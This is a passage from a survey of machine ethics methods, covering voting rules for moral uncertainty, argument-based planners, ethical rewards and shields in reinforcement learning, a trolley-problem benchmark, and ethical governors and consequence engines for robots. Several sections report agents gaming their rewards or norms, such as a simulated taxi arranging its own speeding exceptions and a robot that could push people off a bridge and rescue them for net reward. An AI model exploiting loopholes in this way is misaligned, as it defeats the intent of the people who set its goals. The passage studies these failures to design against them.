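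Another test added a compromise option. The agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people (the compromise), or let it hit $X$ people. These options score −1, −2 and −$X$ under utilitarianism, and −4, −1 and 0 under deontology. Nash voting almost never chose the compromise, because the theory with more credence could force the choice of its top-scoring option. Variance voting often chose it. The table shows why for $X=10$ and equal credences. It treats the case as a single decision, so the spread of each theory's scores is calculated from these three options alone.

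| Option | Utilitarianism, rescaled | Deontology, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert towards two people | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Neither theory ranks diverting the trolley first, but both rank it well above their worst option. With these numbers, it comes out best for any credence in utilitarianism between about 23% and 88%.

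Variance voting failed a different test, in which Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent in the switch case a "doomsday" button worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. Neither theory would choose the button, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously pulled the switch. The button widens the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one death and ten counts for little. If the case is treated as a single decision with $X=10$, the agent pulls the switch when its credence in utilitarianism is above 50% without the button, but above 77% with it. Nash voting did not have this problem.

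A designer could delete an option as absurd as doomsday, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to do this in general. They point to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which says that if a voting rule without a random element always respects unanimous preferences, and adding an unchosen option never changes its result, then one voter dictates every outcome. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences, but adding an unchosen option can change its result. They suspect that Nash voting avoids this problem but can violate unanimous preferences. They also found Nash voting hard to train because the theories' strategies often failed to stabilize.

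Proportional say can give too much influence to a theory about trivial matters. Suppose one theory concerns only table manners and another concerns life and death. Variance voting would rescale their preferences to have the same spread, so at equal credence the two theories would have equal influence over the agent's behaviour as a whole. This is what the principle is meant to do if the theories really are incomparable. If they are merely difficult to compare, the agent discards important information about how much more is at stake under one than the other.

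### Defending a choice in hindsight

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed "hypothetical retrospection", a procedure that needs neither an average nor a vote. The agent imagines each way its choice might turn out and asks whether, looking back from there, it could still defend the choice. It judges by its present values and by what it knew when it chose, so bad luck alone is no reason for regret.

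*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) explains this with Hansson's choice between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads. If you toss the coin and lose, you have nothing, but you can say you had an even chance of something far better than an apple. If you take the apple, you have no such answer to the complaint that you gave up that chance, so you should toss the coin.

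Their program makes this an exchange of arguments. For every possible outcome of every action, it creates an argument that the action was acceptable. It then compares outcomes of different actions in pairs and asks two "critical questions", which for a utilitarian theory are:

1. Did the other action's outcome have greater utility than this one?
2. Did the other action also have greater expected utility when the agent chose?

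If both answers are yes, the other outcome's argument attacks this one. For a rule, the questions are whether this outcome broke the rule when the other didn't, and whether this action was more likely to break it. The losing coin toss is not attacked, because the answer to the second question is no.

With only one utilitarian theory, the program chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Because of the second question, no attack on that action succeeds, and any action with lower expected utility has at least one outcome that loses to it. The program then adds an explanation but doesn't change the decision. It can change the decision only when several theories conflict.

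In one test case, a university's automated library can recommend a book to a student the night before an exam. The recommendation would raise the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, but it relies on other students' borrowing records. If only passing matters, the library recommends the book. If a rule against misusing data also applies, every outcome of recommending the book is open to attack. Making no recommendation is open to attack only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so the library makes no recommendation.

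### Several theories in one decision process

The library makes a single choice from a list of outcomes that somebody has written down. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to policies, so the agent can plan a series of choices and work out their outcomes itself.

The model, a "multi-moral Markov decision process", has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities over a limited number of steps, but it uses several moral theories to evaluate what happens. It tracks a different kind of information for each theory, such as a running total of utility or a record of whether the agent has broken a rule. The designer ranks the theories, and two or more may share a rank. A lower-ranked theory can't overturn the judgement of a higher one, while theories of equal rank have to be reconciled by argument. A second version adds a morally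 neutral goal and a cost for each action, for agents that also have a task to perform. By contrast, a planner that solves for a single moral constraint can't represent a disagreement between theories.

The arguments now concern the possible histories $h$ of a policy $\pi$. The policy's non-acceptability is a count of the attacks on them, weighted by probability:

$$N(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,n(h)$$

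where $n(h)$ is the number of attacks that succeed against history $h$. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest total. A policy with a total of 0 has no outcome that the agent would be unable to defend.

The case study is an old problem in which Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin, and the agent has to decide whether to steal some for him. If it waits two hours instead, Hal has a 0.16 chance of living. His death has a utility of −10, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Stealing has an expected utility of −5, so on utility alone the agent should steal unless Hal's chance of surviving the wait is above 0.5.

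We now add a ban on stealing. If we apply the two questions to each theory separately, as in the library case, and count at most one attack per theory on each outcome, we get the following verdicts.

| Rank of the ban | Attacks that count against stealing | Attacks that count against waiting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0 | 0.84 | Steal |
| Below utility | 0 | 0.84 | Steal |
| Equal to utility | 1 | 0.84 | Wait |
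| Above utility | 1 | 0 | Wait |

If the ban on stealing ranks above utility, the choice is to wait, because stealing is certain to break the ban and waiting is certain not to. If the ban ranks below utility, utility determines the choice, and the ban matters only in a tie. If the two rank equally, the ban counts against every outcome of stealing, while utility counts against waiting only in outcomes where Hal dies.

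So equal rank doesn't give the two theories equal influence. The agent waits because a theft is certain and Hal's death is only very likely. The severity of the death matters only in determining which action has the higher expected utility. If a hundred people needed the insulin and would all live or die together, the count against waiting would still be 0.84, and the agent would still wait. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same insensitivity to stakes in Nash voting. It comes from comparing theories without putting them on a common scale.

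### The two-stage planner

Comparing every policy with every other would take far too long, so Kolker and colleagues divide the work into two stages. The first is a heuristic search based on multi-objective AO*, an algorithm for planning with uncertain effects and several measures of success. It uses optimistic estimates to avoid exploring unpromising actions, and it drops any candidate policy that another beats on all the measures. The second stage lays out the possible histories of the remaining candidates, generates the attacks and chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

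The full insulin problem has 286 combinations of state and time. With the theories ranked equally, the planner found a policy with a non-acceptability of 0.109. With an absolute ban added, this rose to 0.237. Planning took between 52 and 77 milliseconds.

Both figures are far below the 0.84 in the two-option version, presumably because an agent with more choices over time can find policies that are easier to defend. Each added theory is another source of attacks, so totals from different sets of theories aren't on the same scale, and the rise from 0.109 to 0.237 doesn't mean that the second policy is morally worse. The totals are useful for comparing policies within one set of theories.

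The speed is encouraging, but 286 combinations is a very small problem. If each step can turn out in two ways, a ten-step policy can have 1,024 histories, and comparing each history of one policy with each history of another takes about a million comparisons per theory. The first stage reduces the number of policies, but not the number of histories in each. It also becomes less effective as theories are added, because a policy that looks bad on most measures survives if it does best on one.

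### What the method assumes

The planner calculates a policy's moral worth from what each step contributes, which suits utilitarianism and counts of broken rules. It suits fairness less well, because no single visit contributes a fixed amount of fairness. Whether a robot has divided its help fairly among ten patients depends on all of its visits taken together. A designer can handle this by storing each patient's share in the state, but then the number of states grows very quickly.

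Retrospection also looks back from the end of each history. Kolker and colleagues (2023) leave open whether an agent may ignore someone's unhappiness if it makes up for it before the end. The tests for whole plans had the same gap, and adding a variable that records the harm closes it here too. Where a history ends also matters, and Hansson wants each branch to run far enough to include everything morally relevant. In the insulin case, a history that ends after two hours may leave out what happens next week to the person whose insulin the agent took.

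Someone also has to choose the theories, translate them into numbers or rules, and rank them. Szabo and Modgil criticize work on moral uncertainty for representing theories "thinly", as functions that score actions, which loses the reasons behind the scores. They suggest that an assistant could instead argue with its user about which consideration matters more in a given case. In their example, a woman planning a holiday decides that carbon emissions matter more than the hotel's price this time, because she will hardly be in her room.

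The rule for combining theories is itself a moral choice. In the burning corridor, expected choiceworthiness sends the robot right and the median sends it left, with the same theories and credences. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses different rules for different cases, including expected choiceworthiness where theories are comparable and variance voting where they assign numerical values but share no common scale. *MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning by language models, has the model choose. Its prompt describes a situation and lists approaches to select from, including committing to the most defensible theory, consulting several without reducing them to one number, maximising expected value, and choosing whatever leads to the least harmful outcome. This lets the rule fit the case, but a model that picks its rule after seeing the options could also pick the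 one that gives the answer it was already likely to give.

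## Ethical limits on agents that learn from reward

Most of the planners described so far start with a model of what each action will do. A reinforcement learning agent has no such model. It tries actions, observes which state follows and what reward it receives, and gradually learns a policy. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects it after each step:

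$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent has just found and what it expected. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If the old estimate is 10, the reward is 5 and the best estimate in the next state is 8, then $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$ give a new estimate of 10.22. After enough trials, the agent can do well by choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state.

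An agent that learns only from penalties has to do something wrong before it can learn to avoid it. Training in simulation avoids harming real victims, but the agent then learns only about the wrongs the simulation includes.

Baum and colleagues use a small test world to show what can go wrong. A robot delivers parcels across a narrow bridge over a river. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot drives onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, that person falls in. A robot rewarded only for fast delivery will learn to knock people off the bridge and leave them to drown.

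### Making the ethical reward large enough

The most direct remedy is to add an ethical reward, but the designer then has to decide how much it should count. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, show how to calculate this. They use multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a separate reward for each objective. A policy is ethical if no other policy has a higher expected ethical reward. The best ethical policy is the one that also earns the most task reward. Their algorithm looks for a weight $w$ that makes this policy the optimum of a single combined reward:

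$$R=R_{\text{task}}+w\,R_{\text{ethical}}$$

An ordinary learning agent can then train on the combined reward without knowing that it has two parts.

Suppose the delivery robot has four possible policies with the following expected totals. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Task | Ethics | Combined, $w=0.4$ | Combined, $w=0.6$ | Combined, $w=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore everyone | 10 | −8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
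| Wait at the bridge, but never rescue | 8 | −4 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Wait and rescue | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Never leave the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two policies are ethical in this model (we assume that nobody blames a robot in its depot), and waiting and rescuing is the better of the two. It beats ignoring everyone if $5>10-8w$, so $w$ must exceed 0.625. It beats waiting without rescuing if $5>8-4w$, so $w$ must exceed 0.75. Any weight above 0.75 therefore makes waiting and rescuing the best policy.

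If the number of policies is finite, some weight always works. Every unethical policy earns less ethical reward than the best ethical one, and a large enough weight makes that shortfall exceed whatever the policy gains on the task. The algorithm avoids comparing every pair of policies by considering only those that are best for some weight. In the example these are the first three, and the threshold is the weight at which the third overtakes the second.

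The result partly answers the earlier objection to putting ethics in the reward, since the designer no longer has to guess the exchange rate. But the weight is valid only for the environment and rewards used to calculate it, so doubling the task reward would raise the threshold to 1.5. The designer also needs to know the environment well enough to calculate the values of its policies, which learning was supposed to make unnecessary. The guarantee also applies to the optimal policy, which a real agent only approximates. At a weight of 0.8, rescuing leads by only 0.2, so a small error in the robot's estimates could leave people in the water.

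The proof also takes the ethical reward as given. If a designer gives 5 for each rescue and −3 for each person knocked off the bridge, the robot can earn a net reward of 2 by pushing someone off and then rescuing them. A policy that does this as often as possible would count as ethical, and increasing the weight on the ethical reward would only strengthen the incentive to follow it.

Later work extends the method to more values and more agents. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* trains a simulated vehicle on safety, comfort and achievement, and the vehicle's behaviour changes with how the designer ranks these values. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) designs environments in which several agents learn ethical behaviour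 together while each pursues its own task.

A weighted sum of rewards can't express every moral aim, however. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery truck that serves two clients and should neglect neither. If the weights differ, the truck serves only the client with the higher weight. If they are equal, every division of the deliveries scores the same, including one that gives a client nothing. Maximising the smaller of the two clients' totals makes the truck serve both, but this objective isn't a weighted sum, and the truck has to keep track of whom it has already served.

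Averages can hide the same neglect. A truck that picks one client at random each morning is fair over a year, but every day one client gets nothing. Deschamps and colleagues therefore distinguish between scoring the average result of many runs and averaging the scores of individual runs. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) adopts the second approach for ethical agents.

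### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a small open language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using rewards that state moral values explicitly as formulas. Developers usually train such models on people's preferences between answers, which leaves the underlying values implicit.

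In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defecting always earns a player one more point in that round than cooperating. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points, so cooperating raises it from 4 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the other player defects. The deontological reward is a penalty for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round.

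The model learned moral strategies from these rewards. Moral training could also undo a selfish strategy it had learned earlier from its own points, and some of the moral strategies carried over to several other two-player games.

The design is easy to inspect because anyone who disagrees with its values can point to the formula. But a player that always cooperates earns the maximum under both rewards, so success in this game can't show whether a model has learned to care about total welfare, to keep a norm or just to give one answer. The other games are a better test, and transfer to them was only partial. Writing a formula for the moral quality of a business email is also much harder than writing one for a choice between two moves.

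### Supervisors and the Pinocchio pipeline

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues introduced a supervisor that restricts an agent's choices without changing its reward. At each step, the supervisor receives the agent's observations and uses defeasible deontic logic to determine which actions are legal. The agent then chooses the legal action with the highest estimated reward. If the rules and observations are correct and a legal action exists, the agent complies from the start of training, whereas an agent that learns from penalties has to break the rules before it learns to follow them.

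The supervisor's weakness is that it checks only one step at a time. Suppose the delivery robot legally drives onto an empty bridge, and people then step onto both ends. The robot is not allowed to push them or to block the bridge. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that the agent is badly prepared for this because it has learned to predict rewards but not violations.

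Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, judges each action after the agent takes it rather than before. It builds on later work by Neufeld, in which an agent learns to estimate both the future reward and the future violations for each action. Pinocchio represents the learning agent, and a group of software advisers plays his conscience, Jiminy Cricket.

Each adviser represents a stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, and supplies arguments about when a norm applies. Suppose a driverless taxi stops on the road, which a norm forbids. The company's argument that the vehicle is a taxi attacks the norm, and the police's argument that there is a parking place nearby attacks the company's argument. The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects every argument that the accepted ones attack, and repeats these steps on the arguments that remain. Here it accepts the police's argument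 and rejects the company's, so the norm applies and the taxi receives a violation signal of −1.

After training, the taxi chooses the action with the highest reward among those with the fewest expected violations. In Alcaraz's example, a customer is waiting at the roadside in a 50 km/h zone.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking place at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
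| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50. A weighted sum would lead to the same choice only if the penalty for each violation were more than 40. When avoiding violations takes priority over earning fares, no fare is high enough to make the taxi stop on the road.

Under this strict rule, the taxi would give up any reward to avoid the slightest extra risk of a violation. Alcaraz therefore adds a tolerance $\delta$. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict rule picks the first. A tolerance of 0.3 also allows the second, which the agent then picks for its higher reward. A tolerance also stops the agent from rejecting a good action because of a tiny estimation error. But it applies separately to each decision, so small increases in expected violations can add up over a journey.

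In a simulated town of 10 by 10 squares, the taxi trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop processor. It then earned 77 of a possible 79 points without any violations. The taxi needs the advisers only during training, so a company can remove them afterwards and keep its arguments private. However, the taxi can't follow a new norm until it has trained again.

### Arranging one's own exceptions

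In one version of the simulated town, the taxi was allowed to speed if it was carrying a passenger in the evening, because it was then running late. Time without a passenger carried no penalty, so the taxi learned to wait until evening to collect its passenger and then drive fast. Alcaraz had not intended this, but the taxi earned the maximum reward and committed no violations.

Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Neufeld and colleagues' "vegan" Pac-Man offers a similar opportunity. The agent may not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when it is next to an orange one. Since eating ghosts earns points, the agent can score more by looking for orange ghosts.

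Neither a larger penalty nor a stricter filter would help, because the agent breaks no rule. Alcaraz's remedy is to record whether the agent itself caused the exception. The agent is responsible if it took an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. It then ranks its aims in this order:

1. Avoid violations.
2. Avoid acting against a norm after causing the exception to it.
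3. Maximise reward.

A more elaborate version also requires a list of the agent's legitimate goals. For example, a household's energy agent may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its share of a common pool. An agent that uses less so that it can buy and store cheap electricity is avoiding the norm, but one that uses less because it gave some of its share to the neighbours may buy. Alcaraz tested the methods on six small cases of this kind. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one, the three-step ranking in four, and the most elaborate version in all six.

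The six cases have no randomness, and Alcaraz describes the definition of norm avoidance as preliminary. In a realistic environment, almost every action slightly changes the probability of some exception. A taxi that takes a slower street becomes slightly more likely to run late, so under this definition it would be responsible for being late even if it had a good reason to go that way.

### Shields that learn from criticism

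Baum and colleagues' robot also has a filter that removes forbidden actions, known in safe reinforcement learning as a shield, but the robot starts with no moral rules and learns them from criticism. Its shield uses Horty's default rules, such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them".

At each step, the robot lists the morally relevant facts and works out its obligations. It then finds which basic moves could begin to fulfil each obligation and keeps only the moves that fit every obligation. Suppose someone is drowning and someone else is standing on the bridge, in the robot's way. The robot has learned to rescue people and to wait when the bridge is occupied, but has no ranking for the two rules. It would have to move south to reach the drowning person, which the waiting rule forbids. The robot therefore picks a rule at random. If it picks the waiting rule, the shield removes the move south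 and the robot stands still.

A human judge now tells the robot that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The robot adds this as a rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above every rule it acted on. The next time it faces the same conflict, it will go to the rescue.

People routinely criticise each other in this form, so the judge doesn't need to write logic or choose numbers. The guarantee is conditional, though, because the robot acts on the best reasons it has, and these are good only if the judge's criticism was good. A single correction also applies very widely, so after learning to put rescue above waiting, the robot would knock three people into the water to reach one. If a second judge objected to that, the robot would have to rank waiting above rescue as well, and the ranking would become circular. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback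 to future work. They also assume that someone has already listed, for every position, the moves that begin a rescue.

Their paper contains no experiments. Dargasz (2025) built the first working version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, using different mechanisms for different obligations. A shield enforces the ban on pushing people off the bridge by removing forbidden moves. It is less suited to rescues, because removing moves doesn't teach a robot an efficient way to reach someone. A separate neural network therefore learns to carry out rescues, and the reasoning module switches control to it when someone is drowning.

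In the first tests, the robot learned its reasons from an automated judge and behaved as those reasons required. Dargasz also compared it with a robot trained on weighted ethical rewards and considers the results promising for the reason-based design. The tests took place in versions of the same bridge world, so they don't show how well the method works when there are hundreds of relevant facts. Dargasz acknowledges that the reasoning neglects consequences and their probabilities, and suggests that future work use expected outcomes to rank reasons. That could prevent the robot from drowning three people to save one, but the designer would again have to put numbers on outcomes.

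### Obeying rules and weighing reasons

A filtered agent can seem merely obedient, because no part of it weighs a life against a late parcel. Its learning component estimates only delivery rewards, and the agent avoids pushing people because another module has removed that option.

Baum and colleagues reply that this criticism fits a fixed rulebook better than their own design. Their robot represents the fact that someone is drowning as a reason, compares it with its other reasons and restricts its actions accordingly. It can cite that reason afterwards, and a critic can challenge the reason. Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist favour it. They in turn criticise ethical rewards for requiring a number for the moral quality of every action.

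The reply works for the robot as a whole if weighing reasons means only applying a ranking to them. But it doesn't show that the robot understands the ranking. The robot puts rescue first because a judge once told it to, and it can't work out whether the judge was right.

The two designs also fail differently, which matters more for safety than the question of who counts as a moral agent. If the reasoning module fails, the part trained on deliveries will drive straight through the people on the bridge. A robot trained on ethical rewards has no such module to lose because its caution is part of the learned policy, but that caution is much harder to inspect or correct. Using both seems sensible for a robot that works near people, with a shield to enforce the few most important obligations and an ethical reward to make the underlying policy less dangerous.

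### Improving a policy without breaking the constraint

Makarova and Abbas enforce the constraint while improving the policy. Their constraints are obligations in Expected Act Utilitarianism, such as reaching a ward without a collision at least 90% of the time. The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint and goes through the states one by one. In each state, it calculates the probability of success after each possible action, discards actions whose probability is below the threshold, and switches to the best remaining action if this increases the expected reward. It stops when it can no longer improve the action in any state.

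The result is only a local maximum, meaning that no permitted change in a single state would improve it. Suppose a robot passes two junctions on its way to the ward, and each has a shortcut with an 8% risk of collision. The first shortcut saves five minutes and the second saves one. Taking both would reduce the chance of success to about 85%, below the required 90%. If the robot starts with a policy that takes only the second shortcut, it can't add the first, and giving up the second would add a minute to the trip. It never finds the better policy of taking only the first shortcut, because that requires changing both choices together.

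Occasional random changes can free the algorithm from such traps. In a test with six states, the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard with a probability of at least 0.85. Without random changes, the algorithm got stuck. It did best when it chose a random permitted action 40% of the time, finding the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. That is a low success rate for a problem so small that Makarova and Abbas could identify the best policy by checking every one.

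(As printed, the algorithm's check also has a gap. Suppose the robot earns a little reward for each step on its charger and currently plans to leave for the ward at once. Staying for one more step passes the check, because the calculation assumes that the robot will follow its old policy afterwards and leave. But once staying becomes the policy, the robot stays at every step and never arrives. The designer should therefore test the constraint again on the finished policy, as Makarova and Abbas did in their experiments.)

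The calculation needs the transition probabilities, so an agent that doesn't know them has to estimate them first. Alcaraz doubts that this is feasible in large environments and notes that the method doesn't cover conflicting norms.

### Ninety-eight trolley problems

These methods are hard to compare because each comes with its own small test world. *MoralityGym* offers a common benchmark of 98 environments, all variations on the trolley problem. A robot on a grid has to reach a goal while trolleys run towards people, animals or other robots. The robot can pull levers, push bystanders and sometimes sacrifice itself.

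Each environment comes with a "morality chain", a list of norms in strict order of priority. A policy receives a score from 0 to 1 on each norm, and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher weight follows from those below it:

$$w_{i-1}=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1+\sum_{j=i}^{k}w_j\Big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of norms and $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a norm's score that counts as significant. With $\beta=0.01$ and two norms, the weights are 200 and 1, so an improvement of 0.01 in the higher norm's score outweighs any change in the lower one's score.

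In one environment, a trolley will kill five people unless the robot diverts it towards three others or pushes one bystander in front of it. The formula gives the scores below for two chains, one that puts avoiding personal harm first and one that puts minimising deaths first.

| Action | Deaths | Score, personal harm first | Score, deaths first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
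| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first chain, letting five people die instead of three lowers the robot's score by 0.002 points. A score close to 1 may therefore show only that the robot obeyed the highest norm.

The benchmark's evaluation compared five agents. Two used PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with one trained on the task reward alone and the other on the task reward minus a moral cost. Two more used methods from safe reinforcement learning, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which are designed to maximise the task reward while keeping the moral cost below a limit. The fifth acted at random. The table summarises the results for 14 combinations of scenario and chain.

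| Method | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, task reward minus moral cost | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Random actions | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| PPO, task reward only | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

Subtracting a moral cost from the reward worked best in all 14 combinations, although much of the literature on constraints warns against this approach. The designers had tuned the balance between reward and cost by hand, and the cost already contained the weights of the chain, which was evidently enough in a small environment with known stakes.

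PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random actions in 13 of the 14 combinations. A safety method can therefore include a moral limit in its objective and still fail to learn to respect it. Random agents do fairly well in some scenarios because they rarely push anyone at the right moment.

The benchmark's method of calculating moral cost could also teach an agent bad habits. Breaking a norm such as "do not push" adds to the moral cost only the first time in each episode, so an agent that has pushed one person has no further reason under that norm to avoid pushing another. The strict order also does not allow two norms to be equally important. The five approaches compared so far do not include methods designed specifically for norms, such as a normative supervisor, a shield built from reasons or a separate estimate of violations.

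## Robots that check or simulate an action before taking it

Shields and supervisors filter a learning agent's choices, and the same design works for a robot that doesn't learn. A separate component between the controller and the motors checks each proposed action, then allows, blocks or replaces it. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis calls such systems constraint-based. Their designers assume that much of a robot's reasoning doesn't directly involve ethics, so one subsystem can handle the ethics and constrain the rest. "Global" systems, by contrast, treat every decision as an ethical one.

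### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech built the best-known early version, the "ethical governor", in 2008 and 2009. They named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine running within safe limits. It was meant to stop armed military robots from using force in any way that would violate the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement.

The governor stores each rule as a prohibition or an obligation, with a logical condition and an explanation in plain language. When the controller proposes to use force, the governor turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then compares these statements with the rules:

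1. If the condition of any prohibition is true, the governor suppresses the action.
2. If no prohibition applies, it looks for an obligation whose condition is true. If there is none, it suppresses the action anyway.

This is stricter than standard deontic logic, because force needs a positive reason as well as the absence of a prohibition. An action that passes both steps must still pass a check on the harm it would do to civilians. When the governor suppresses an action, it reports the rule responsible to the planner and the human operator. In one simulation, the controller proposed attacking soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property.

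The governor can only be as good as its information, and Arkin's team openly made the very large assumption that a robot would be able to identify targets accurately in war. Dennis and Slavkovik add that the governor's reasoning is ad hoc and isn't based on a formal logic, so its method doesn't guarantee that its deductions are correct. Arkin told the journalist Hyman that only the US Defense Department could say whether it would use the design.

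Arkin's laboratory later adapted the governor for care. Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes a robot that mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can leave a patient's face blank, which caregivers may misunderstand. The governor checks what both people do, and if either breaks a rule of acceptable behaviour, it prompts the robot to intervene with words and gestures instead of stopping the robot from acting. Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati evaluated it in 2017 by showing videos of the interventions to people aged 60 or older and interviewing them. Such interviews can show whether the interventions seem appropriate, but not whether they improve a real relationship.

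### Simulating the next ten seconds

Arkin's governor compares the current situation with rules. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) instead built a "consequence engine", described in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that predicts the outcome of each possible action. It tests each action in turn in a simulation of the robot, its surroundings and anyone moving nearby, scores the danger to everyone involved, and passes the results to the part of the controller that selects actions.

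In one example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground with a robot nearby. A score of 0 means safe and 10 means fatal.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

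Let $h(a)$ be the danger to the person if the robot takes action $a$. The rule is

$$\text{choose}\;\begin{cases}\text{an action that is safe for the robot} & \text{if } h(a) \text{ is the same for every } a\\[2pt] \text{an action with the lowest } h(a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $h(a)$ is 4 for "ahead right" and 10 for every other action, so the robot moves ahead right and blocks the person's path. If the person were walking away from the hole, $h(a)$ would be 0 for every action, and the robot would choose one that keeps itself safe.

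Winfield and colleagues note that this closely resembles Asimov's First Law. But Lindner and colleagues' Asimovian principle would forbid all four actions, since each leads to a harm that another would avoid. The consequence engine can still choose because it ranks harms, so it accepts a minor collision to prevent a fall. It also gives the person's safety absolute priority over the robot's, so the robot would drive into the hole even if that reduced the danger to the person only from 10 to 9.

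### One person in danger, then two

The experiments used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One had the consequence engine, and another stood in for the human and drove straight towards a virtual hole that it couldn't detect. The simulation ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so each half-second of computing gave 300 seconds of simulated time, enough to test about 30 actions for 10 seconds each.

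Each action meant driving to one of 30 points on a grid. To score so many actions, Winfield and colleagues used a formula that favoured points near the robot's goal. If the simulation showed that someone was in danger, a stronger term in the formula favoured points near that person.

On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. With one "human" in danger, it always left its route and got in the human's way, making it turn aside. Winfield and colleagues don't say how many runs these two experiments had. In the third, two "humans" headed for the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one of them in about 58% and both in 9%, which works out at 14 runs with no rescue, 16 with one and 3 with two.

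The robot often failed because it dithered, as in one run Winfield (2014) describes. The engine started afresh every half-second and kept no record of its previous choice. Since the two humans were in equal danger, neither rescue scored clearly higher, and the robot tried to carry out both at once until it was too late for either.

When the robot succeeded, it was largely because of noise. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first and the robot set off before the second appeared. Starting afresh also has an advantage, because the engine assumes that people move in straight lines, and frequent new simulations correct the resulting errors as the robot gets closer.

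Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two humans, but they thought such a rule needed ethical rather than engineering grounds. Their reasoning makes sense for a choice between a child and an adult, but it is less convincing for two identical humans at equal distances, where the robot could fairly toss a coin and stick to the result. This would probably also have saved one human in nearly every run, since the robot never failed when only one was in danger.

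### Asimov's laws on a humanoid robot

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) develops the consequence engine into an "Ethical Layer" for NAO humanoid robots. A second NAO played the human. The arena had two destinations, one of them dangerous, and the human could give the robot a spoken order to go to either.

About once a second, the layer simulated up to five options: going to each destination, or to one of three points on the human's expected path. It calculated each robot's safety from its predicted final distance $d$, in metres, from the dangerous spot:

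$$I=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

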